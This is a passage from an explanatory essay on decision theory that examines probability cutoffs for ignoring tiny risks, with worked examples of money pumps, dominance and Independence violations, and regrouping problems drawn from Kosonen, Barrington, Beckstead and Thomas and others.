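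Now take an agent whose cutoff has levelled off at 10% for prizes of this size. It values the old raffle at 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives. Both prizes in the new raffle have probabilities below 10%, so it values the new one at nothing. Beckstead and Thomas repeat the improvement 1,000 times, until the mechanism saves nobody when it fails, to show that a timid agent must object at some point, and this agent objects to the first improvement.

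They also argue that timid preferences depend strangely on distant places. Suppose there is a chance p that a faraway galaxy contains n people, whatever anyone here does. One option creates n people here with a tiny probability q, in a case where the distant people don't exist. Another creates a trillion times as many people here with probability p, in the case where the distant people do exist, and p is more than a trillion times greater than q. The second option is obviously better. But suppose p is just below the agent's cutoff and p + q equals it. If the agent counts everyone in the universe, the first option gives a chance of p + q that n people exist, which is high enough for the agent to consider. The second gives a chance of only p that anyone exists, which the agent ignores, so it chooses the first.

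The agent can avoid this mistake by using U to measure only the difference its choice makes. Both q and p are then below the cutoff, so the options tie, and the agent picks the second using a tie-breaker based on full expected utility. The agent therefore needs a baseline, a view of what would have happened anyway.

### Ignoring what contributes little

One stakes-sensitive cutoff is meant to exclude outcomes that add little to expected utility, rather than to stop muggers. It sets t(U) = c/U, where c is a small fixed amount. The agent then ignores an outcome with utility U and probability p when pU, the amount it would add to expected utility, is less than c. With c = $1, the cutoff is 1 in 1,000 for a prize of $1,000 and 1 in a million for a prize of $1 million. Lundgren and Stefánsson attribute a version of this cutoff to Fiksel, who in 1985 called a risk *de minimis* if its expected value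 was below a threshold.

This cutoff falls towards zero as the prize grows, so it gives no protection against a mugger who can name any prize. It also can't separate long shots that seem worth taking from ones that don't. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek describes a warlord who, in return for some pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Kaczmarek would accept this offer, but not a shifty stranger's offer to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so an agent who looks only at whether pU is above c must count both or ignore both.

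The better defence is that it saves effort. Each ignored outcome would have changed the total by less than c, so ignoring m of them changes it by less than m × c. Suppose c is $1 and the agent ignores 12 outcomes across two options, which it then values at $500 and $450. The true gap is within $12 of $50, so the agent has certainly chosen the better option. (This works only if the agent treats the ignored outcomes as worth nothing and leaves the other probabilities alone. Rescaling them could add a larger error.)

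The cutoff can save an agent work because it doesn't need exact values of p and U to tell that pU is below c. Rough upper limits are enough. A homeowner who is sure that the contents of a shed are worth at most $500, and that the yearly chance of a burglary is below 1 in 1,000, knows without looking up crime figures that the expected yearly loss is under 50 cents.

The homeowner should still lock the shed if it costs nothing. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that a *de minimis* rule lets people ignore even free safety measures when a risk is small enough. As a shortcut, the rule makes sense only when c is no more than the cost of thinking about the risk or doing something about it.

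### Splitting a large loss into small ones

The error limit of m × c is useful only while m is small, and other people may be able to make m large. Suppose a company offers an agent $5 to sign a contract with 200 clauses, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the agent $500. The expected loss from each clause is 50 cents, so with c = $1 the agent ignores them all and signs. The contract costs it $100 on average, and there is an 18% chance that at least one clause takes effect. The agent would have refused a contract with a single clause that had a 20% chance of costing $500, even though the expected loss is also $100. The error is still within the limit of 200 × $1, but a $200 limit is too high to protect an agent that gains only $5 by signing.

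This can happen without anyone intending it. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a population that faces a risk too serious to ignore, but is divided into local groups small enough that each group's share of the risk can be ignored. In the earlier example, a chemical in food is expected to kill 300 people out of 300 million. Suppose officials ignore anything that causes less than 0.001 expected deaths. A national official would act on the chemical, but if a million local officials each look after 300 people, each expects 0.0003 deaths and does nothing.

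Officials seemingly should assess the whole population, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no one can. A regulator would have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect and every other chemical people may introduce later. According to *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), Aven and Seif replied that the principle is still useful for handling risk in practice. That is plausible when the decision-maker draws up the list of risks and the list is short, but much less plausible when someone else draws it up.

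One repair is for the agent to stop ignoring clauses once the expected losses it has ignored add up to $1. It would then ignore two clauses, count the other 198, and value them at −$99. Pruss (2022) considers a similar limit on the total *probability* an agent ignores, and objects that such a limit doesn't settle which outcomes to ignore. In his game with 1,000 equally likely results from −$1 to $998, a 2% limit allows the agent to ignore 20 of them. Ignoring the lowest 20 makes the average $508.50, and ignoring the highest 20 makes it $488.50. A limit on total expected contributions is less open to this objection, because the answer is never wrong by more than the limit, whichever outcomes the agent ignores. But the agent has to keep a running total, which uses up some of the effort it was trying to save.

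The other repair is to combine outcomes before deciding what to ignore. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes this for a fixed cutoff of one in a million, but finds that combining payoffs of very different sizes can bring fanaticism back. Suppose a prospect offers ten million units of utility with a probability of one in 1.5 million, and one unit with the same probability. Combined, they give a 1.33 in a million chance of about five million units on average, which is above the cutoff. Yet nearly all of that value comes from the larger prize, which the agent was supposed to ignore. The essay therefore combines only payoffs of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. It acknowledges that this fails if there are two million equally likely payoffs, each 100 times bigger than the one before.

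Combining the losses protects the agent from the contract. Each of the 200 clauses could cost $500, so the agent treats them as one expected loss of $100 and refuses to sign. If the company varied the amounts, the agent could combine the losses within each factor-of-ten band. There are only ten such bands between $1 and $10 billion, and the agent would ignore less than $1 of expected loss in each, or less than $10 in total.

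### Promises and threats

An agent could also have one cutoff for gains and a lower one for losses. Many people would ignore a one in a million chance of a fortune but not the same chance of death. The precautionary principle similarly lets weaker evidence justify action as the possible harm gets worse. Beckstead and Thomas note that someone who only wants to avoid recklessness about good outcomes can trim only the top tail of a prospect.

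But the choice between recklessness and timidity also arises for losses. Suppose the cutoff for gains levels off at one in a million, while the cutoff for losses falls towards zero. The victim can now ignore the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days. But if the mugger instead threatens 10¹⁸ days of misery, and the victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he means it, the expected loss is 1,000 days of misery, so the victim pays. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism to cover losses as well as gains. By that definition, this agent avoids fanaticism about gains but is still fanatical about losses, because it treats any given bad outcome as less bad than a tiny risk of a large enough disaster.

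If the cutoff for losses levels off above zero, the agent ignores threats with probabilities below that level, but it is also timid about disasters. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which 10⁸⁰ people will suffer for a year with a probability just below the cutoff. The agent considers this no worse than a very slightly higher probability that one person will suffer for an hour. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about good outcomes.

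If an agent has different cutoffs for gains and losses, its choices can also depend on what counts as a loss. Kaczmarek's stranger offers to prevent a quadrillion deaths. If the baseline is that those people will die, he is offering a gain, and an agent with a high cutoff for gains can ignore him. If the baseline is that they will live, refusing him risks a loss, and the agent may have to pay, even though the outcomes and their probabilities are the same. An agent with a single cutoff for gains and losses of the same size would not have this problem.

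Separate cutoffs for gains and losses can also make an agent turn down good bets. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 for gains and 1 in a million for losses. A gamble has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million, so it is worth $100 − $10 = $90 on average. The agent ignores the win, counts the loss, and would pay up to $10 to avoid the gamble. If losing $1 million would hurt the agent more than winning $10 million would help, it might have a good reason to refuse, but it could then give the loss a larger negative utility instead of using a separate cutoff.

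## Can a shifting cutoff reverse choices when no probability has changed?

An agent can reverse its choices even if every probability stays the same, either by moving its cutoff or by grouping the possibilities differently before applying the same cutoff. In Kosonen's example of regrouping, a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and the agent ignores any state with a probability below 2%.

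| Number picked | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B pays | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C pays | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

The agent puts two numbers in the same state if they lead to the same payoffs in the prospects it is comparing. When it compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 share a state with a probability of 2%, just enough to count. A is worth 0.02 × $1,000 = $20, so the agent prefers it to B's $10. When it compares B with C, the number 1 is in its own state, with a probability of 1%. The agent ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When it compares A with C, the numbers 1 and 2 are in separate states, because C pays $1,000 on one and $1 on the other. The agent ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's $0.

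These preferences are cyclic, like those of the academic with the three professorships. An agent that starts with C and judges each offer separately will pay 50 cents to swap C for B, 50 cents to swap B for A, and 50 cents to swap A for C. It then has C again but has lost $1.50, all before the machine picks a number.

An obvious way to avoid the cycle is to group the numbers once for the whole menu. If A, B and C are all available, 1 and 2 have to be separate states, so the agent ignores both. It then values B at $10, C at $1 and A at nothing, so its preferences don't form a cycle. But without C, 1 and 2 form a single state again and the agent prefers A to B. The choice between A and B depends on whether C is available, even though the agent would not choose C.

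This reversal breaks two principles that many people find plausible. Under contraction consistency, an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed from the menu. The agent chooses B from all three options, but B is not acceptable when only A and B are left. Under expansion consistency, if X is acceptable on a menu that includes Y, and Y is acceptable after more options are added, then X is still acceptable too. A is acceptable when only A and B are available, but when C is added, B is acceptable and A is not.

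Kosonen points out that an agent with cyclic preferences must violate contraction consistency. Whichever option it picks from the whole cycle, it would prefer some other option if offered only those two. Grouping by the whole menu therefore removes the cycle only while all three options are available. A dealer who shows the agent two at a time can still collect the $1.50.

The agent could instead compare each prospect with a fixed baseline, such as receiving nothing. A is then worth $20, B $10 and C $1, whatever other options are available. But this method violates dominance. In Kosonen's example, one space programme gives humanity a 3% chance of surviving for two billion years and a 2% chance of surviving for five billion. Another gives a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. Under either programme, humanity otherwise survives for one billion years. The first programme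 turns out at least as well in every state, but an agent with a cutoff just above 2% ignores the five billion years in both. It values the first programme at about 1.03 billion years and the second at 1.04 billion, so it prefers the second.

Even a change of random device can reverse the agent's preference. Kosonen returns to the two prospects that led an agent who ignores unlikely outcomes to violate dominance. The first pays $10 with probability 0.50 and $100 with probability 0.01, and the second pays $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. When the same states determined both payoffs, an agent who ignored unlikely states correctly preferred the second. Kosonen now gives each prospect its own coin, which pays $10 on heads, nothing on tails and $100 if it lands on its edge. With the same 3% cutoff, the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge. The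 agent now prefers the first prospect because it has the better chance of $10 in the remaining states, although each prospect has the same chance of each prize as before.

### An option that nobody takes

A cutoff that depends on the menu can have the same effect without any regrouping. Suppose an agent wants to take unlikely outcomes more seriously when more is at stake, so it uses a cutoff of 2% if the largest payoff on the menu is under $10,000, and 0.1% otherwise. It can choose a sure $20 or a 1% chance of $5,000, and sometimes the menu also includes a jackpot ticket with a 0.01% chance of $10,000.

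| | Without the jackpot | With the jackpot |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 2% | 0.1% |
| Value of the gamble | $0 | $50 |
| Value of the sure $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Value of the jackpot ticket | not available | $0 |
| The agent chooses | the sure $20 | the gamble |

Now suppose the agent has the sure $20 and looks only at the present menu. A dealer puts the jackpot ticket on the table, and the agent pays $1 to swap its $20 for the gamble. The dealer takes the ticket away, and the agent pays $1 to swap back. Each round costs it $2, so after ten rounds it has paid out the whole value of the $20. The dealer never has to honour the jackpot ticket, because the agent never chooses it. (Foresight or a commitment to an earlier plan might protect the agent, but neither is part of its cutoff rule.)

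A new option can be a good reason to change one's mind if it gives information about the existing options. A diner who avoids fish in unfamiliar restaurants might order it after seeing live lobsters by the door, because they suggest that the kitchen buys fresh seafood. But the jackpot ticket gives no information about the gamble, which has a 1% chance of paying out whether or not the ticket is available.

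It is also odd that the ticket affects the cutoff, since its chance of winning is too small for the agent to count even after the cutoff has fallen. The agent could avoid this by ignoring payoffs with a probability below 0.1% when setting the cutoff. But the dealer could then offer a ticket with a 0.15% chance of $10,000. The agent would count this ticket but never choose it, because it is worth only $15, and adding it would again make the agent switch from the $20 to the gamble.

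A better repair is to set each gamble's cutoff using only the size of its own prize, as the function t(U) does. The gamble then has the same cutoff on every menu, so the dealer can't change its value by adding or removing other options. The agent is still reckless or timid with such a cutoff, but it isn't exposed to this pump.

### The same risk at work and at home

An agent's cutoff can also differ between parts of its life, such as work and home. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million this year, which is an expected loss of $100. Its cutoff at work is 1 in 1 million, so it counts the risk and would pay up to $100 for insurance. Its cutoff at home is 1 in 10,000, so it ignores the risk and thinks the insurance is worthless. An insurer sells the agent insurance at work for $60 and buys it back at home that evening for $1.

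The agent is now $59 poorer and has the same risk as it had that morning. If it does the same the next day, it will have lost $118, more than the cover was worth, and will still be uninsured. Going home was enough to cause this loss, without anyone adding an option to the menu or regrouping any states.

People can have good reasons to be more careful at work, where a loss might fall on clients or put other people out of work. Those reasons justify giving the loss a larger negative utility, not using a different cutoff. In the example, the same person loses the same $10 million in both settings.

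The agent could attach the cutoff to the type of risk rather than to the place where it makes the decision. This stops the insurer as long as each risk belongs to only one type, but American regulators' cutoffs show that a risk may belong to more than one. Their cutoff for cancer from a workplace chemical is about a thousand times higher than the one for an air pollutant. If someone works in a factory and lives beside it, a 1 in 10,000 risk from one chemical would be acceptable under the workplace cutoff but a hundred times too high under the air pollution cutoff.

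Lundgren and Stefánsson accept that a context-sensitive cutoff is supposed to give different answers in different contexts, but they object that this only raises the harder question of which context to use. Their example is about a national population and the local groups within it, but a single person who answers a work email at home has the same problem.

### Finer descriptions

An agent can reverse its choice just by describing its situation in more detail. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. If the cutoff is 1 in 15,000, the householder counts the risk of releasing asbestos and doesn't drill. But the risks of releasing blue and brown asbestos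 are each only 1 in 20,000, so a householder who lists them separately ignores both and drills.

Someone could therefore put the drill away, read a leaflet about the two types, and get the drill out again, even though the leaflet gives no reason to think asbestos is less likely. Expected utility theory doesn't have this problem, because two chances of 1 in 20,000 add up to one of 1 in 10,000. The company that split a large loss into 200 clauses exploited the same weakness in a different kind of cutoff.

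An agent that always used the most detailed description, since it contains the most information, could be left with nothing to evaluate, as in Pruss's game. Martin Smith points out that the householder could also distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact amount and composition of the dust, each less likely than 1 in 15,000. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about a gift that is certain. If the devil offers someone a year of happy life, they can think of it as one payoff with a probability of 1, or as a trillion slightly different payoffs, each with a probability below one in a billion. If they use the second description and a cutoff of one in a billion, they would ignore all of the payoffs.

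Kosonen thinks the least arbitrary way to avoid this is to group outcomes by utility, so that two outcomes count as different only if the agent prefers one of them. The two types of asbestos then count as one outcome, and so do outcomes that differ only in ways the householder doesn't care about, such as details of the dust. But the agent also grouped the numbers this way when its preferences formed a cycle, so the method doesn't prevent cycles.

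It also makes the agent very sensitive to small differences in value. Suppose prospect A now pays $1,001 instead of $1,000 when the machine picks 2. The payoffs for 1 and 2 now differ, so each payoff has a probability of 1% and the agent ignores both. It values the improved prospect at nothing and switches to B. It would even pay to have the extra dollar taken away. Kosonen describes a more serious case, in which someone might ignore a high chance of preventing a catastrophe because that chance is made up of many unlikely scenarios that differ slightly in value.

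Grouping roughly equal payoffs would help here, but the groups need boundaries. If a new group starts at $1,000, the agent treats $1,000 and $1,001 as the same but $999 and $1,000 as different.

Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. Their cutoff is 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will kill 100 people in one building. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to kill 99 people in one building or 101 in another. Boris therefore has to count his 0.4% risk, but Doris ignores hers because it is split into two risks of 0.2%. Barrington argues that the two situations really are different, so a rule about the correct way to describe a situation won't help. An agent with such a cutoff will ignore a risk of any size if it is split into enough pieces.

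Barrington gives any killing an infinitely negative value, so grouping by utility would put the 99 deaths and the 101 deaths together, but it wouldn't if each death counted for the same finite amount. Suppose each death does, and Doris's two buildings hold 100 people each. The two outcomes are equally bad, so she groups them, counts a 0.4% risk and cancels the test. Then one person crosses to the other building, leaving 99 people in one and 101 in the other. The outcomes are no longer equally bad, so she counts their risks separately and goes ahead. If that person crosses back, she cancels again. The probability of a malfunction and the expected number of deaths stay the same throughout.

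### Lowering the cutoff until something remains

If every outcome falls below the cutoff, the agent can lower the cutoff until some outcomes count. Kosonen notes that this doesn't work when every outcome has probability zero, as when a dart could land on any of infinitely many points. She acknowledges that such cases may be rare in practice.

The case of Barrington's third commander, Morris, shows a problem that doesn't depend on infinity. The chance that his missile will malfunction is just under the 0.3% cutoff, so he ignores it and plans to run the test. Someone then offers him a prize, chosen at random from, say, 1,000 prizes of different values, if the test succeeds. A successful test with any particular prize has a probability of about 0.1%, so every outcome is now below the cutoff. If Morris lowers the cutoff far enough to count the prizes, he must also count the malfunction, which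 is about three times as likely as any one of them. He then cancels the test because of an offer that could only have made it better.

The agent could instead use a relative cutoff, ignoring an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome. As Martin Smith explains, the agent then always has at least one outcome to consider, but the rule may have no effect. If the householder distinguishes millions of outcomes that are all about equally likely, none of them is much less likely than another.

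A relative cutoff also depends on how finely the agent divides the good outcomes. In Barrington's example, an agent faces a 99.8% chance of safety and a 0.2% chance of harm, and ignores any state less than 0.3% as likely as the most likely state. It ignores the harm at first, because 0.2 ÷ 99.8 is about 0.2%. But if it divides safety into two equally likely states, such as a safe test on a dry day and a safe test on a wet one, each has a probability of 49.9%. The harm is now about 0.4% as likely as either safe state, so the agent has to count it.

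In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore leads either to cyclic preferences or to verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was supposed to prevent. (The name refers to Nicolaus Bernoulli's idea of ignoring small probabilities.) Trimming the tails of each prospect separately can't produce a cycle, because a prospect's value doesn't depend on what else is available. If Cibinel is right, tail trimming must sometimes give fanatical verdicts instead.

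### Choosing the cutoff to get the right answer

Barrington also explains why someone might want to move the cutoff deliberately. Suppose the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work is small enough to ignore. Now suppose a second car is wired so that hitting a pedestrian would set off all the world's nuclear weapons. The chance of a collision is the same, but it seems wrong to ignore it in the second car. With a fixed cutoff, the driver would be equally willing to drive either car.

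The same pressure arises when two risks differ only in probability. One of Barrington's doctors can give a patient a clear vaccine, which has a 1 in 100 million chance of being fatal, or a pink one, which has a 1 in 1 million chance. The doctor ignores risks below 1 in 500,000, so she has no reason to prefer the clear vaccine. Normally she could break the tie by comparing full expected utilities, but she regards killing a patient as infinitely bad, so both vaccines have an expected utility of negative infinity. A doctor who gave the death a finite value could break the tie this way, but would still choose the pink vaccine if it were a cent cheaper, because the two options would no longer be tied.

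A defender of cutoffs might set one between the two risks, at 1 in 50 million. The doctor then counts the danger of the pink vaccine, and prefers giving the clear one to giving none, and giving none to giving the pink one. But suppose a blue vaccine becomes available, with a 1 in a billion chance of being fatal. To make blue the best option, the defender has to lower the cutoff below 1 in 100 million. The doctor now counts the danger of the clear vaccine too, and prefers giving none to giving the clear one. Barrington objects that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others.

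This change does no harm while there is blue vaccine in the freezer, because the doctor will use blue. It matters if the doctor has to plan for running out. While blue is still available, the doctor plans to send the patient home if the last dose goes to someone else. Once that dose is gone, there are fewer options, the cutoff rises again, and the doctor wants to give the clear vaccine after all. This is dynamic inconsistency, because the doctor had planned for the shortage and has learned nothing new about the safety of any vaccine.

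The defender could instead give each *act* its own cutoff. To test this, Barrington imagines someone who has promised not to play the trumpet while a housemate, Leonard, is at home. Leonard is at home on one random night in 365. With a cutoff of 1 in 350, the agent ignores the chance that he is in and feels free to play. A rich friend then offers a bet that costs a penny if Leonard is out and pays $1 billion if he is in. An agent who ignores that chance would refuse the bet, but one with a lower cutoff for betting than for playing would accept it.

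The friend then offers a choice between a gold trumpet and a silver one. Playing the gold trumpet also counts as accepting the bet, and playing the silver one counts as declining it. If the agent uses the higher cutoff for the gold trumpet, the bet seems to waste a penny. If it uses the lower one, it has to count the chance of breaking its promise, which it regards as infinitely bad. Either way it prefers the silver trumpet. But if the friend offered the bet separately once the agent had started to play, the agent would accept and end up with exactly what the gold trumpet offered.

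Barrington suggests ruling out acts that are too likely to break a duty, instead of ignoring unlikely states. The agent adds up the probabilities of all the ways an act could break the duty, so splitting a risk into smaller pieces makes no difference. It then chooses among the remaining acts by their full expected value. But this means counting every unlikely outcome of those acts, including the chance that Pascal's mugger will keep his promise.

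## Why do preferences change as events unfold, even with a fixed cutoff?

An agent's preferences can change even if it always uses the same cutoff and divides up the possibilities in the same way. The probabilities change as the agent learns more, so a possibility that was once too unlikely to count may become likely enough to count.

A patient ignores any outcome with a probability below 1%. One person in 500 has a certain heart defect. A screening test detects every case but also gives some healthy people a positive result, so 2% of people test positive. A positive result would raise the patient's chance of having the defect from 0.2% to 10%, and it would be reasonable to worry more after that. But suppose the clinic asks before the test whether the patient would want preventive treatment after a positive result. The patient ignores the 0.2% chance of testing positive and needing the treatment,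 but counts the 1.8% chance of testing positive and not needing it, and so plans to refuse. If the result is positive, the chance of having the defect is now above the cutoff, and the patient wants the treatment after all. This is dynamic inconsistency, because the patient had already planned for a positive result.

Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem. A positive result multiplies both chances by 50, to 10% and 90%, so the treatment is nine times as likely to be unnecessary as necessary before and after the test. If it is worth having after a positive result, it was therefore worth planning for. The cutoff changes that ratio because it removes the smaller chance before the test but not afterwards.

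If each state determines both what the agent will learn and what it will get, learning can only rule a state out or make it more likely. With a fixed cutoff, the agent may therefore start to count a state it used to ignore, but it will never start to ignore a state it used to count unless that state has been ruled out.

### Mixing in a third prospect

Before the test, each of the patient's plans combines a 2% chance of a positive result with a 98% chance of the all-clear. Adding the same 98% chance to both plans reverses the patient's preference between them, which violates Independence.

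Kosonen shows that all the main versions of the cutoff rule violate Independence in this way. She compares a sure good outcome with a fair chance of a much better one. Suppose the choice is between $100 for certain and a 40% chance of $1,000, and the cutoff is 1%. The agent values the gamble at $400 and prefers it. Now suppose the agent has only a 2% chance of receiving whichever it picks, and otherwise gets nothing. The sure $100 becomes a 2% chance of $100, which the agent values at $2. The gamble becomes a 0.8% chance of $1,000, which is below the cutoff, so the agent ignores it and prefers the 2% chance of $100.

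Lowering the cutoff doesn't prevent the reversal. If the cutoff is t and the gamble pays off with probability q, the preference reverses whenever the chance of receiving the chosen prospect is between t and t/q. In the example, this range is 1% to 2.5%. Because q is less than 1 for any gamble that isn't certain to pay off, t/q is larger than t and the range is never empty.

Violating Independence is not obviously a fault. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of getting nothing. The same person prefers a one in three chance of $3 million to a two in three chance of $1 million, since they might get nothing either way. Gustafsson thinks these preferences are irrational, but they are at least easy to understand. A cutoff that ignores a possible disaster is harder to excuse.

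### Paying to lose a way out

Suppose an agent with a 1% cutoff holds a ticket that pays $1 with a probability of 98%. The other 2% of the time, the ticket gives the agent a gamble, E, which loses $1 million with a probability of 40% and wins $1 with a probability of 60%. If E comes up, the agent may swap it for nothing before playing it. At the start, a dealer offers to remove this right to swap, leaving the ticket otherwise the same, for one cent. (The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is that of Kosonen's money pump.)

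The decision tree begins with the choice of whether to pay the cent. Both branches then lead to the same chance event, in which E comes up 2% of the time. If the agent has paid, it has no more choices to make and has to play E. If it hasn't paid, it reaches a second choice, between playing E and swapping it for nothing. That gives three possible plans:

| | E comes up and loses | E comes up and wins | E doesn't come up |
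|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.8% | 1.2% | 98% |
| Pay the cent | −$1,000,000.01 | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Don't pay, and swap E | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Don't pay, and play E | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

The agent uses backward induction. Once E has come up, its two results have probabilities of 40% and 60%, so both are too likely to ignore. E is then worth 0.4 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.6 × $1 = −$399,999.40, and swapping it is worth $0, so the agent would swap.

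At the start, the chance that E comes up and loses is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, so the agent ignores it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.992. Paying is worth $0.99, because the agent gets that amount in both remaining states. If it doesn't pay, it expects to swap E, so not paying is worth (0.98 ÷ 0.992) × $1, or about $0.988. The agent therefore pays the cent.

It does so because it ignores the only state in which swapping would save it $1 million. In the other state where E comes up, swapping costs it $1. To the agent, the right to swap is just a 1.2% chance of losing $1, so it would pay up to about 1.2 cents to be rid of it. With nothing ignored, keeping the right is worth $0.98 and giving it up is worth about −$7,999. So the agent pays a cent to become about $8,000 worse off on average. It would pay the same cent if E could lose a trillion dollars, since it doesn't count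 the loss.

Trimming the tails, the version of the rule that did best on dominance, doesn't prevent this. An agent that trims 1% from each end values paying at $0.99 and not paying at (0.97 ÷ 0.98) × $1, or about $0.9898, so it narrowly prefers to pay. An agent that ignores unlikely outcomes does worse. If E happens 1.05% of the time and the gamble then loses 95% of the time, the chance of losing is 0.9975%, which is below the cutoff. The chance of getting nothing after a swap is 1.05%, which is above it. This agent would pay a cent to be stuck with a gamble that will almost certainly ruin it if E happens.

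A 1% cutoff is very high, and a more realistic one would make the pump less profitable. If the cutoff were one in a billion and E had a probability of two in a billion, the dealer would have to offer about a $10 million win against a $1 billion loss before the agent would pay even a cent. But the agent would still pay, and the possible loss could still be as large as the dealer liked.

### Is the agent really being exploited?

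Paying the cent leaves the agent exactly one cent worse off, in every state, than refusing to pay and then playing E, which is why this counts as a money pump and not just a bad decision.

The agent might reply that it never had the option of refusing to pay and then playing E, because it knew it would swap E. Kosonen answers that a money pump is a test of the agent's preferences. The agent would have kept its cent if its preferences had been different, so it can't defend them by saying that they ruled this option out. She also argues that the agent would be irrational even if nobody exploited it, because it would commit in advance to playing E if it could do so for free. She acknowledges that a defender could say this only restates the violation of Independence and so begs the question. But the defender must still hold that avoiding a 0.8% chance of losing $1 million isn't worth 1.2 cents,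 and most people would find that hard to accept whatever they think of Independence.

Gustafsson uses a money pump of the same form against anyone who violates Independence in this way. The argument explicitly assumes that the agent uses backward induction, is willing to pay some small amount for anything it prefers, and judges each choice only by what can still happen. An agent that held itself to its earlier plans would not satisfy the last assumption and might avoid the pump.

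The same thing happens with good outcomes. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes two boxes, Risky and Safe. There is a 10% chance that both are winners, in which case Risky is equally likely to contain $1 million or nothing, and Safe contains $1,000. Otherwise both are losers, and Risky contains $20 and Safe $10. An agent that ignores chances of 5% or less ignores both the 5% chance of $1 million and the 5% chance of nothing, so it values Risky at $20. It values Safe at 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $10 = $109.

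Now suppose the agent learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has a 50% chance of containing $1 million, and the agent prefers it to Safe's $1,000. If they are losers, it prefers Risky's $20 to Safe's $10. So the agent prefers Safe before it finds out, but will prefer Risky whatever it finds out. Suppose it can either pay a small fee for Safe now, or wait for the news and then take either box for free. It pays to avoid the free information, because it knows it would otherwise choose Risky. Kosonen notes that agents who violate Independence do this more generally.

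Barrett accepts that cutoffs lead to such pumps, but denies that this is a reason to prefer fanaticism, because fanatics face similar problems. For example, a fanatic whose utility has no upper limit values the St Petersburg game more than any prize it can pay, so whatever they win, they would give back the prize and pay a fee to play again. Kosonen also acknowledges that agents with unlimited utility are open to money pumps.

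This supports cutoffs only when the alternative is fanaticism. Barrett concedes that an agent can avoid these problems by putting an upper limit on utility, though he rejects that solution for other reasons. Also, the fanatic's problems come from games with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas three states are enough to exploit an agent with a cutoff.

### Measuring from what the agent already has

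Kosonen sees one way an agent might avoid this problem, if it measures gains and losses relative to the prospect it already holds. In one of her examples, the cutoff is 2%, and the agent's current prospect includes a 1% chance that the gamble loses $1 million and a 1% chance that it wins $1. Planning to swap the gamble for nothing gives the agent a 1% chance of being $1 million better off than under its current prospect and a 1% chance of being $1 worse off. The agent ignores both chances, breaks the tie using full expected utilities, and so prefers to have the option to swap.

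This escape depends on the numbers. In the worked example above, swapping has a 0.8% chance of leaving the agent $1 million better off, which it ignores, and a 1.2% chance of leaving it $1 worse off, which it counts. Swapping therefore looks about 1.2 cents worse than the baseline. Paying the dealer is only one cent worse, so the agent pays.

Barrett leans towards a rule that uses a baseline, but points out that it is open to another money pump. Cold pays $1 million for certain. Medium has a 95% chance of paying $1 million, plus a sure $50, and Hot has a 90% chance, plus a sure $100. Suppose that whenever Medium fails to pay the $1 million, so does Hot, and that the agent again ignores chances of 5% or less. An agent that holds Cold ignores the 5% chance of losing $1 million and will pay, say, $10 to switch to Medium for the extra $50. Moving from Medium to Hot adds only another 5% chance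 of losing $1 million, so it pays another $10. But switching from Hot back to Cold offers a 10% chance of being $1 million better off, which the agent does not ignore, so it pays a third $10 and ends up with Cold again, $30 poorer. The agent learned nothing new along the way, but each trade changed the baseline it used to judge the next.

### Paying for a tiny increase in probability

Kosonen is less worried about another money pump, which concerns the Continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, Continuity requires it to still prefer X to Y when X carries a small enough risk of turning into Z.

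A cutoff breaks this rule at the boundary. Suppose the agent ignores any chance below 1%, so it values a raffle ticket with a 1% chance of $10,000 at $100. It has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being given such a ticket. Its overall chance of the $10,000 is 0.9999%, which it ignores, so it values its position at nothing and will pay a dealer $50 to guarantee it a ticket. The guarantee raises its chance of the prize by one in a million, which is worth one cent in expected value. The dealer keeps the $50 and has to supply a ticket only if the agent isn't given one, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

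Kosonen shows that a similar money pump would still work if the agent ignored a chance of exactly 1% and counted only higher ones. Monton's gradual discounting near the cutoff would reduce what the agent pays the dealer, but a bigger prize could raise the payment again.

She is less troubled by this pump because the agent gets a slightly better chance of the prize for its money. She adds that people who maximise expected utility with no upper limit on utility also accept bets they are almost certain to lose, as in Pascal's mugging, although they won't pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability. Gustafsson calls his argument for Continuity "almost" a money-pump argument. The argument also has little to do with events unfolding, since the agent makes a single choice and never changes its mind.

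### Moving the cutoff with the probabilities

The Independence pump works because learning that E has come up makes the remaining chances 50 times larger while the cutoff stays the same. One repair is to make the cutoff 50 times larger too.

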